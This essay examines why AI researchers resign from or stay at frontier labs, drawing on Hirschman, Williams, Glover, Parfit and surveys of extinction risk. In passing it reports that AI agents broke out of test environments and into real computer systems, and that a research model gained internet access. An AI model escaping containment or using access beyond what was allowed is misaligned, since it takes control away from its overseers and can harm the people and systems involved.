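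According to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Common Dreams, Coxon did not want to participate in an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves. This is conscientious objection in the ordinary sense, since he was refusing the work that Anthropic paid him to do. He objected to the race more than to the technology, so he might accept the same work if labs and governments had agreed on how to proceed.

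On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He then asked researchers at the labs whether they wanted to "kick off a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". (RL is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for success.) Coxon gave his reasons and appealed to colleagues on the day he left, whereas Rotblat had to hide his reason for leaving Los Alamos and Pugwash avoided such appeals for almost forty years.

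Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, so others might judge the company more harshly than he did. Still, his complaint was mostly a prediction about how competition would affect a company that had behaved reasonably well so far, and such a prediction is hard to prove with documents.

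Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay for six before they can keep any, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He did keep his shares in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the race. But someone who only wanted attention could have waited another two months, which makes his account of his motives easier to believe. When TIME asked whether he regretted his earlier work, he said "definitely", although he added that the world had looked very different three years before.

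The post had 169 million views by the middle of September, according to a count reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million, and Sharma's about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of a test environment, and polls found more than 70% of Americans opposed to a data centre in their area. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it in turn, whether or not it is true. The view count is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right or had better reasons than Hinton.

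### The critics who wanted a plan

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon had named no project that regulators could shut down, released no emails and suggested no legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected this to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that was not already public.

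Krietzberg is right that Coxon was not a whistleblower, although Axios called him one in its headline. Coxon was explaining why he would not do a kind of work that both companies openly say they are doing.

The charge that Coxon had no plan is only partly fair, because he made proposals but gave very little detail. In the full post, which Revkin reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), Coxon wrote that agreements between American labs to pace their work had become more viable, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told TIME that, at a minimum, the leading companies should agree not to accelerate the use of powerful internal models to develop their successors. The post did not explain who would check that labs were complying, or what would bring Chinese companies into the agreement.

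The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job", but Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and in the industry for three years. A more serious criticism comes from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. If Newport is right, Coxon refused to build something that his colleagues could not have built anyway. Newport is still angry with the labs, because agents that behave unpredictably can do a great deal of harm without being superintelligent.

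### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) provides a way to think about what a resignation achieves. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Attachment to the organisation, or loyalty, makes people slower to leave and so keeps them there to complain. Managers pay more attention to complaints when they think the people complaining might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses the critics most likely to improve it.

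According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's preparedness framework, a policy on measuring dangerous capabilities, did not say whether the company would release a system that it knew to be in the highest risk category. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems in the top two categories unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted the commitment, and Saunders gives it credit for that, although the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. By the time Saunders wrote about the episode, many or all of the people who had spoken up no longer worked there.

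Kokotajlo had less success from inside OpenAI. He told New York Magazine that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's views, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. Hirschman described a similar pattern in President Johnson's administration, where officials who doubted the Vietnam War became familiar dissenters whom colleagues could hear out and ignore. Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests that loyalty can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Employees wrote essays and argued openly about the danger, but they also called themselves "ants" and would move to duller, lower-status jobs for the mission. He said a person could politely tell someone that they were about to push the world toward destruction and then end the video call.

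Resignations put pressure on a company only if it loses people it needs. Coxon was one of several thousand employees at Anthropic, and there is no sign that his absence delayed a training run. Resignations can spread, though. Futurism reports that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI partly because her close colleague Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on preparing for AGI, had left. By August 2024, the safety researchers who had gone also included John Schulman, another co-founder, and Jeffrey Wu, according to Fortune (2024). When mostly safety staff leave, a company loses people trying to control the technology but keeps most of those making it more powerful.

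Hirschman observed that parents who move their children to a private school still live in a society shaped by the public schools they left. Likewise, a researcher who leaves Anthropic is as exposed as before to whatever it builds, and so has an unusually good reason to keep complaining from outside.

Coxon's departure also seems to have made it easier for people who stayed to speak, though staff at AI companies were speaking up well before he did. Three safety researchers at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly agreed with him. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan regards this public support from current staff as new. However, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a letter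 about the dangers in June 2024, and more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Jakub Pachocki gave his warning the day before Coxon resigned. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast only hours before Coxon's post.

### What the labs did next

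Google released its first Gemini models seven months after Hinton left, and nothing suggests that his departure delayed them. At OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model and that delaying releases for this was acceptable, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, and it disbanded its AGI readiness team when Brundage left. The Obsolete Newsletter took the disbanding of the AGI readiness team as another sign that the company was moving away from its original mission.

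Leike's and Brundage's resignations may have led OpenAI to close their teams, but the two may equally have left because OpenAI had already lost interest in the work, in which case the teams might have closed anyway. Neither explanation suggests that resigning won more resources for safety. The news site Platformer reported in the week Hitzig left that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, but the timing is more likely to be a coincidence in her case, because her complaint was about advertising.

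Departures had a clearer effect on OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign one. OpenAI backed down under pressure after the terms became public. Saunders says the pressure came from inside the company as well as outside.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some work in the summer of 2026, before Coxon resigned, because their models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September, less than two weeks after his post. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explained that a research model had gained limited internet access, which would be enough to explain the pause without Coxon's influence. It also announced that it would prepare safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.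 Saunders had called for these in 2024, and they partly provide the discipline that Robinson wanted. Because there had been so many incidents, it is hard to say how much either man contributed.

Coxon's effect on politicians is easier to see. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and a former Treasury minister in Britain proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders also made use of the resignation, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* shows that he had already been working on legislation.

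### Where they went

Hitzig left the industry, The Times reports, and Sharma planned to study poetry. Coxon told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo started, and explain to people what the future might look like. Brundage founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies so that they do not, as he put it, grade their own homework.

Others joined another frontier lab or started one. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Schulman followed that summer. Wu also moved to Anthropic and has since left. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build superintelligence safely. All four left OpenAI but were still willing to help a competitor build advanced AI, though they may have expected the competitor to be more careful.

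Anthropic's own founders quit OpenAI and formed the company in 2021, as Huamani notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and it presented itself as the more responsible lab. Hirschman's customers discipline a bad firm by taking their business to a better one. When researchers leave to start a better firm, it may well take more care, but it also adds a company to the race. Wu told New York Magazine that Anthropic justified its own speed by describing its competitors as irresponsible, and OpenAI was one of those competitors.

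## Why researchers who rate extinction risk as high still work on frontier AI

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger of AI, but they did not resign from Anthropic with him. They think AI might kill everyone, and they still work for a company that is building it. This choice can be reasonable and sincere, even though it may seem absurd or dishonest to outsiders, but the arguments for staying depend on assumptions that are very hard to check.

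### What AI researchers believe

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two of its surveys. In 2022, 738 people who had published at two leading conferences took part, 17% of those contacted. In October 2023, the group contacted about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid respondents, so that people with no special interest in extinction would also have a reason to answer.

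In 2023 all participants imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. Each participant also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% among the 1,321 people who answered it, and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because some people gave very high numbers. A narrower version, which 661 people answered, asked only about extinction or disempowerment because humans could not control AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot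 be more likely than all of them together, which suggests that people were giving rough impressions.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them assumed a "doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics declined too, the published risk estimates are too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this well by noting that participants who had hardly ever thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These participants are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm.

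O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts every survey that someone started, but the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 4% named alignment and control and 11% named malicious use. Asked to weigh risks against benefits, 54% expected more benefits, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% expected more risks (Tech Brew, 2025).

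The two sets of results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues show that few researchers think first of extinction, which matters a great deal for whether a norm against building superintelligence could spread. They did not ask how likely researchers think extinction is.

Neither survey was limited to researchers at frontier labs. In the 2024 sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Participants in the AI Impacts survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster. They may have become worried because of what they learned or read about the subject because they were already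 worried.

Researchers' views may also have changed since 2023, when 35% of those Grace and colleagues surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The earlier question did not offer stopping as an option, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

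### What Hubinger and Marks said

Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is considerably more alarming than the figure Nolan compares it with, the 10% median that AI Impacts found in 2022 for the question about losing control, because that question set no deadline and included permanent disempowerment.

Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to align a superintelligence. According to The State of AI, Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about future systems that could improve themselves, a caveat that news reports often left out. Someone who believes this can work on today's models with a fairly clear conscience, at least until the lab starts to build self-improving systems.

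Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". Marks also said that developers had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These pressures explain why companies continue but not why a particular employee should help them, which researchers usually justify with one of four arguments.

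### A careful lab is better than a careless one

The first of these, which Coxon heard at Anthropic, is that someone will build superintelligence soon, and whoever builds it first will have the most influence over how safely it happens. On this view, Anthropic is more careful than the other companies that might get there first and will remain so under pressure, so a researcher who is worried about extinction should help Anthropic stay ahead.

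The premise about remaining careful is the easiest to attack. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, describes how competition had already affected the three best-known labs. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research Google could sell, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Ellen adds that staff at all three can use the same reasoning about less cautious rivals. At most one of the three can be the most careful, but all three speed up the race when they act on this reasoning.

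Defenders can reply that a lab that cuts some corners is still better than one that cuts more, and that a leading lab can set an example. After Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied further development to safety measures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents. But a lead only makes the world safer if the lab eventually uses it to slow down while its rivals catch up. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to halt if it could not control the risks, so researchers who rely on this argument are trusting the company to halt voluntarily.

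### Safety research needs the best models

The argument from access applies mainly to people in safety research. A method for controlling powerful AI has to work on powerful AI, so researchers need to test it on the most capable models available. Labs have those models months before anyone else, and they have the chips to run experiments on them. They will also need people who understand the methods when they train the next model. On this argument, safety researchers should work at the labs if their research reduces the danger by more than it adds to it by helping the lab build stronger systems.

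Ellen denies that it does. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly as a method of control, and it made chatbots much easier to sell. Research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

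80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, has defended safety work at the labs. In guidance that Ellen quotes, it argues that the boundary between capabilities and safety research is "extremely fuzzy" and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous. Ellen reasonably asked what this claim was based on, but did not measure the effect either. The argument from access is still stronger than the argument about careful labs, because it applies to a much narrower set of jobs. It does not justify doing pre-training, as Coxon did.

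### Insiders can influence decisions

One commenter who replied to Ellen thought that even capabilities jobs could be worth taking. Members of an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, the commenter argued, so a lab where some people keep saying "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" will end up more cautious than one where nobody does. If a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less worried will probably take it. Managers may also pay more attention to a frightened engineer than to a safety specialist, whose job is to be concerned.

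But Ellen warns that people who work long hours among colleagues on similar pay, at a company that needs to make a profit, can also adopt their colleagues' beliefs and lose their judgment about safety. Managers can also assign them work they never agreed to do. The record at OpenAI is not encouraging. William Saunders and his colleagues won one commitment, but Daniel Kokotajlo found that the company's leaders listened politely and did nothing.

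The commenter replied that there was not yet anything to blow the whistle on, and that insiders would speak up when the danger became real. Some did in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Hubinger's post had more than 40 million views within about two days. It mattered to readers that he still worked on alignment at Anthropic. Insiders can clearly influence the public, but it is much harder to find a case where they persuaded a lab not to train a model.

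Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment, and that he took the role to reduce that risk. Influence is a convincing reason for a board member, who can vote, to take part, but a far less convincing one for a new engineer among several thousand employees.

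### The benefits outweigh the risk

Other researchers stay because they think advanced AI will do enormous good. People are dying of diseases that better technology could cure, and more die with every year of delay. If AI is the quickest way to end this, and the chance of catastrophe is small enough, slowing it down does more harm than good. In *Astronomical Waste & Conscientious Objection*, a blogger who is unsure how dangerous AI is describes being "terrified" of disrupting technological progress. The blogger compares people who refuse for this reason to join the effort against AI to conscientious objectors in wartime, which would make a researcher who keeps building AI the objector.

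The argument compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most critics would settle for building it later. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about three-quarters of one percent of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would still be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. For someone who puts that risk above 10%, as Hubinger does, that is a small reduction to expect from a year of safety research. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept the delay for an even smaller reduction.

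Defenders can answer that a delay might not reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours has suggested that if AI arrives later, it may develop faster and more dangerously, because the world will have more computing power by then. Ellen objects that chip makers are expanding production largely because AI companies buy so many chips, so a real slowdown would slow that growth too. The blogger's readers were not very interested in the benefits. One replied that most people who expect AGI soon don't try hard to slow it down because they think they would fail. Someone can believe they would fail without thinking that the benefits justify the risk.

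### An example with numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, and believes that taking a job at a lab would lower it by 0.01 percentage points, to 19.99%. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the expected number of lives saved is 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800,000. Almost no other career could save as many. A critic accepts the 20% and the arithmetic but thinks that the researcher would raise the risk by the same amount, to 20.01%, which would mean an expected 800,000 more deaths.

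A researcher who takes a job at a frontier lab and a critic who objects may disagree about very little. The job's net effect on extinction risk depends on how much the researcher's safety work lowers the risk and how much helping the lab go faster raises it. Suppose both agree that the safety work removes 0.03 points of risk, but the researcher thinks the extra speed adds 0.02 points and the critic thinks it adds 0.04. The researcher then believes the job lowers the risk by 0.01 points, while the critic believes it raises the risk by the same amount, and that difference is enough to make it either one of the best jobs in the world or one of the worst.

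Nobody can measure an effect as small as 0.01 percentage points. Even if someone could rerun history, a standard statistical test would need about 250 million runs with the researcher at the lab and another 250 million without to detect it reliably. Existing estimates are far cruder. In the AI Impacts survey, the median changed by five percentage points between two versions of a question, which is 500 times the effect that the researcher and the critic are arguing about.

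The size of the effect is also doubtful. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If each of them lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, together they would lower it by 53 points, but the starting risk was only 20%. So 0.01 is too high for a typical employee, though it might be right for a few.

A cautious researcher might put the chance of helping at only 55%, and the chance of doing an equal amount of harm at 45%. The expected benefit then falls to a tenth of what it was, or 80,000 lives. If the researcher's confidence drops from 55% to 45%, the expected result is a loss of 80,000 lives instead. With so little evidence on the question, a generous salary could shift someone's confidence by ten points, and so could a few months among likeable colleagues who are all sure that they are helping. Critics have biases too, especially those who have already given up a job at a lab and would like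 to have been right.

### What researchers say about their motives

Jasmine Sun, a journalist, has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, including both friends and strangers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, Sun said she asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They continued to build AI even though they expected it to displace a great many workers within a few years.

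Some of the researchers told Sun they were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity. Others thought the technology was coming whatever they did, and some wanted to secure their own future in case everyone without a stake in AI ended up in a "permanent underclass". A person who thinks nobody can stop AI has good reason to secure a stake in it. Neither of these last two reasons appears among the four arguments above, which are all about what is good for the world.

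A few influential people in AI told Sun that they did not much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One, at a conference, was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after superintelligence arrived. Sun does not think this view is common inside the labs, but a warning that humans could lose control would not persuade someone who holds it.

Sun also found that "doomer" had become about the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. It suggests an unambitious pessimist who would have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution. People gain status by launching something disruptive, such as a start-up that promises to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this discourages impressionable young people from entering safety research, although technical safety work has suffered less, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have taken the danger seriously. Stigma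 in this part of the industry therefore currently falls more on people who urge caution than on people who build.

Nobody else can check these conversations, and Sun did not choose the researchers at random. But unlike people making public statements, the researchers had no audience to impress apart from Sun. Public statements sound nobler. For example, according to Zeteo, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas wrote on X that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" to raise humanity's chance of survival by 1%, and that he expected many colleagues would too. He may well mean it, but the claim can't be tested because nobody can offer him that trade.

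### Mixed advice from 80,000 Hours

Many people who worry about AI consult 80,000 Hours before they apply to a lab. In the guidance that Ellen quotes, it says that whether a job is a good idea depends on the person and the role. It says that a leading but careful AI project "could be a huge force for good", but tells readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. It would also prefer slower progress in capabilities, all else equal.

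When Ellen complained about this, a member of the organisation's staff replied that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", because of the skills and connections they would gain. In 2024 the organisation became more worried about the labs. It still thought some people could do more good there than anywhere else, but warned that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up the technology.

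Ellen's more practical complaint was about the 80,000 Hours job board. It listed posts at Anthropic and OpenAI as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and readers could go straight to an application without seeing the warnings. Another commenter suggested that recommendations from an organisation known for wanting people to do good would improve the labs' image. 80,000 Hours removed one of the posts Ellen had flagged, for a software engineer on a data team, because it looked more like capabilities work than the original advertisement had suggested.

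## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Hans Bethe said that somebody else would have done his work on the hydrogen bomb if he hadn't, and some AI researchers told Jasmine Sun much the same about their own field. Both claims are about replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. As an argument for taking a job, replaceability needs three premises:

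1. If this researcher refuses the work, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if the researcher had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse than it would otherwise have been.

If someone else would do the work anyway, and only results matter, then the researcher does nothing wrong by taking the job. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Philosophers have mostly disputed the premise that only results matter. Whether someone else would do the work depends on the labour market, and the answer is different for a new graduate than for one of the few people who have led a large training run.

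### A chemist offered weapons work

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health limits what he can do, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the post will go to a rival who has no scruples and would push the research along faster.

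If George accepted the job, his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Utilitarians, who judge an act by the total wellbeing it produces, therefore have to tell him to take it, but Williams thought many people would doubt that this could be the right answer. *Utilitarianism and Integrity*, lecture notes from Pomona College (2019), attributes two complaints to him. The first is that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what other people do. If the rival develops a new nerve agent, a utilitarian counts that against George, who could have been in the laboratory working more slowly. The second is that utilitarian thinking is incompatible with integrity, because George would have to drop one of his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans made that useful.

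George's rival plays the same role as the reckless competitor in the argument for joining a careful lab. But George does good only if he is worse at the job than his rival. A researcher who took a pre-training job to keep out a more eager colleague would have to remain fairly unproductive without losing the job.

### What one refusal changes

Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the authorised Polish translation of a 1975 paper, discusses a scientist in nearly the same position as George. Glover observes that if "someone else will do it" is a good excuse, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse. Someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, or to run a gas chamber at Belsen, and most people don't take it seriously as an excuse in those cases. Yet Glover, who was sympathetic to judging acts by their consequences, thought the excuse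 very difficult to refute on those terms.

Glover separates the argument that someone else will do the work from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answers the second claim with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. This applies quite well to AI, because thousands of people each bring a powerful system slightly closer. But it does not answer the argument that someone else will do the work, because if another bandit had been waiting to take the same bean, the villagers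 would have lost it anyway.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not help much either. The philosopher David Lyons pointed out that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It is alarming to imagine every scientist working on chemical weapons, but not to imagine every scientist taking such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, since the same number of people would end up making weapons.

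Glover is more persuasive on the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for useful research instead, which the person who takes the job might never have done. Accepting would raise the standing of weapons work among colleagues who respect the scientist. Refusing on principle does a little to discredit it, whereas a rival who lost the job to him would only have complained about the job market. Someone who has refused also won't look like a hypocrite when criticising those who accept. And a scientist who took the job intending to work as slowly as possible would have to deceive people every day, a habit that could easily spread to the rest of his life.

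Several of these effects depend on colleagues knowing about the refusal. Joseph Rotblat kept his objection secret, so it could hardly change the reputation of work on the atomic bomb. Jacob Coxon's objection was public and could affect how AI work is regarded even if Anthropic filled his post the next day.

Glover admits that the side effects won't always settle the matter. Bertrand Russell's refusal would have influenced a great many people, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by accepting. Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals could spread among researchers in the same way. But usually nobody can tell in advance where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, so a researcher deciding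 whether to resign has little idea how much weight to give the possibility of starting one.

### Harms that people do together

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody when considered alone. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made the result worse, because the man would have died anyway. If an act were wrong only when it made the result worse, neither would have done anything wrong, although they plainly murdered him.

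The leading AI companies are in a similar position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" agreed that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. If either Anthropic or OpenAI stopped, the other would carry on, so each company can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little. On Parfit's view, this does not excuse them all, any more than it excuses the two gunmen.

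Parfit's reasoning is harder to apply to George's case. Both gunmen fire, but if George takes the job, his rival does nothing, so it seems odd to say that they harm people together. The reasoning is therefore more convincing about researchers at several labs, who are all building these systems, than about one new employee and the candidate who came second.

This view is also less clear about what somebody acting alone should do. Parfit says that when people could do good jointly, each ought to contribute if each believes that enough others will. A researcher who expects nobody else to stop could accept this and keep working, which is one reason to want joint stoppages.

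### Complicity when the result is fixed

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that one helps others commit. Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the bomber crews who attacked Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft flew that any single crew made almost no difference to the fire. Kutz still held each airman accountable, because each intentionally took part in the group's attack. If Kutz is right, a researcher can have a reason to refuse even when the lab is certain to finish the model on schedule.

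This account depends heavily on what people intend. Someone who designs a training run intends to help build the system, while a cook in the company canteen probably does not. Safety researchers, who know that their work also helps the company finish the model, are somewhere in between.

Glover considers an older and simpler idea, which he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that such people avoid doing wrong themselves, but others will probably suffer as a result. He gives another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots one. If the visitor keeps his integrity by refusing, all twenty die.

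The objection that refusing only keeps the researcher's own hands clean while others bear the harm is strong when refusing makes things worse. But the argument that someone else will do the work usually assumes that refusing changes nothing. In that case refusing harms nobody, except perhaps the refuser's own family, and even a modest reason not to take part could be enough. So a researcher who wants to answer the worry about complicity has to show that the replacement would be worse, which is much harder to know than whether there would be a replacement.

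### How much labour one departure removes

Economics offers a rough way to estimate how replaceable a worker is. When a worker leaves a market altogether, employers compete for those who remain, which raises pay a little. Higher pay attracts some new workers, but it also makes employers hire fewer people. The net effect on employment depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, treated here as a positive number, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to work increases when pay rises by 1%.

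Call these *d* and *s*, and suppose that *L* people work in the market and pay rises by a small fraction *p*. Employers then want *dpL* fewer workers, and *spL* more people offer to work. Pay stops rising when these two changes together make up for the one person who left:

*dpL* + *spL* = 1, so *p* = 1 / (*L*(*d* + *s*))

The net loss of labour is the number of jobs that employers give up, *dpL*, which comes to

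***d* / (*d* + *s*)**

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, one departure reduces employment by 0.5 / 1.5, or one third of a worker. In a market of 1,000 people, pay would rise by about 0.07%, which would attract two-thirds of a worker, on average, and employers would do without the other third. These elasticities are only illustrative, but they show that "someone else will do it" can be mostly true without being completely true. It is completely true only if employers will pay any wage needed to keep the same number of staff, or if a tiny rise in pay brings in unlimited recruits. If no rise in pay would attract anyone new, a departure removes a whole worker.

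A lab that fills a vacancy may also hide the effect of a resignation. It might hire from a rival, which hires from a university, which leaves a post empty. If the resignation reduces the total supply of labour by a third of a worker, that loss then falls on the university, where the person who resigned will never see it. This can also weaken the objectors' case, because frontier labs can outbid most other employers, so much of the lost labour may come from harmless work elsewhere and very little from superintelligence.

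The formula counts workers but doesn't account for their skill or caution. It also treats other people's willingness to step in as fixed, though stigma could change it. If fewer researchers were willing to replace a colleague who had refused, and the supply elasticity fell from 1 to 0.5, a hundred refusals would shrink the field by about 50 workers instead of 33. A professional norm would therefore increase both the number of refusals and the effect of each one.

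### Why senior researchers are harder to replace

Better pay can attract many competent programmers to AI within months, but it can't quickly produce another person who has spent years running large training projects. If the supply elasticity for such people is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is still 0.5, one departure reduces the number employed by 0.83 on net.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes companies hiring repeatedly from the same small pool. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Moves like these don't reduce the number of people building advanced AI, but they show how few substitutes the companies think they have. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and on knowledge that teams build over long periods, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people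 who stay.

Senior researchers also direct other people's work. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes the company's most senior staff as the people who decide which problems are worth working on. Counting the loss of one of them as the loss of a single worker probably understates it, because a team without its best judge of ideas may spend months on bad ones.

Even so, refusal by someone hard to replace is more likely to delay a technology than to prevent it, because rivals can often find the same method, as Bethe expected the Russians to do. The delay is likely to be shorter when more labs are working on similar problems.

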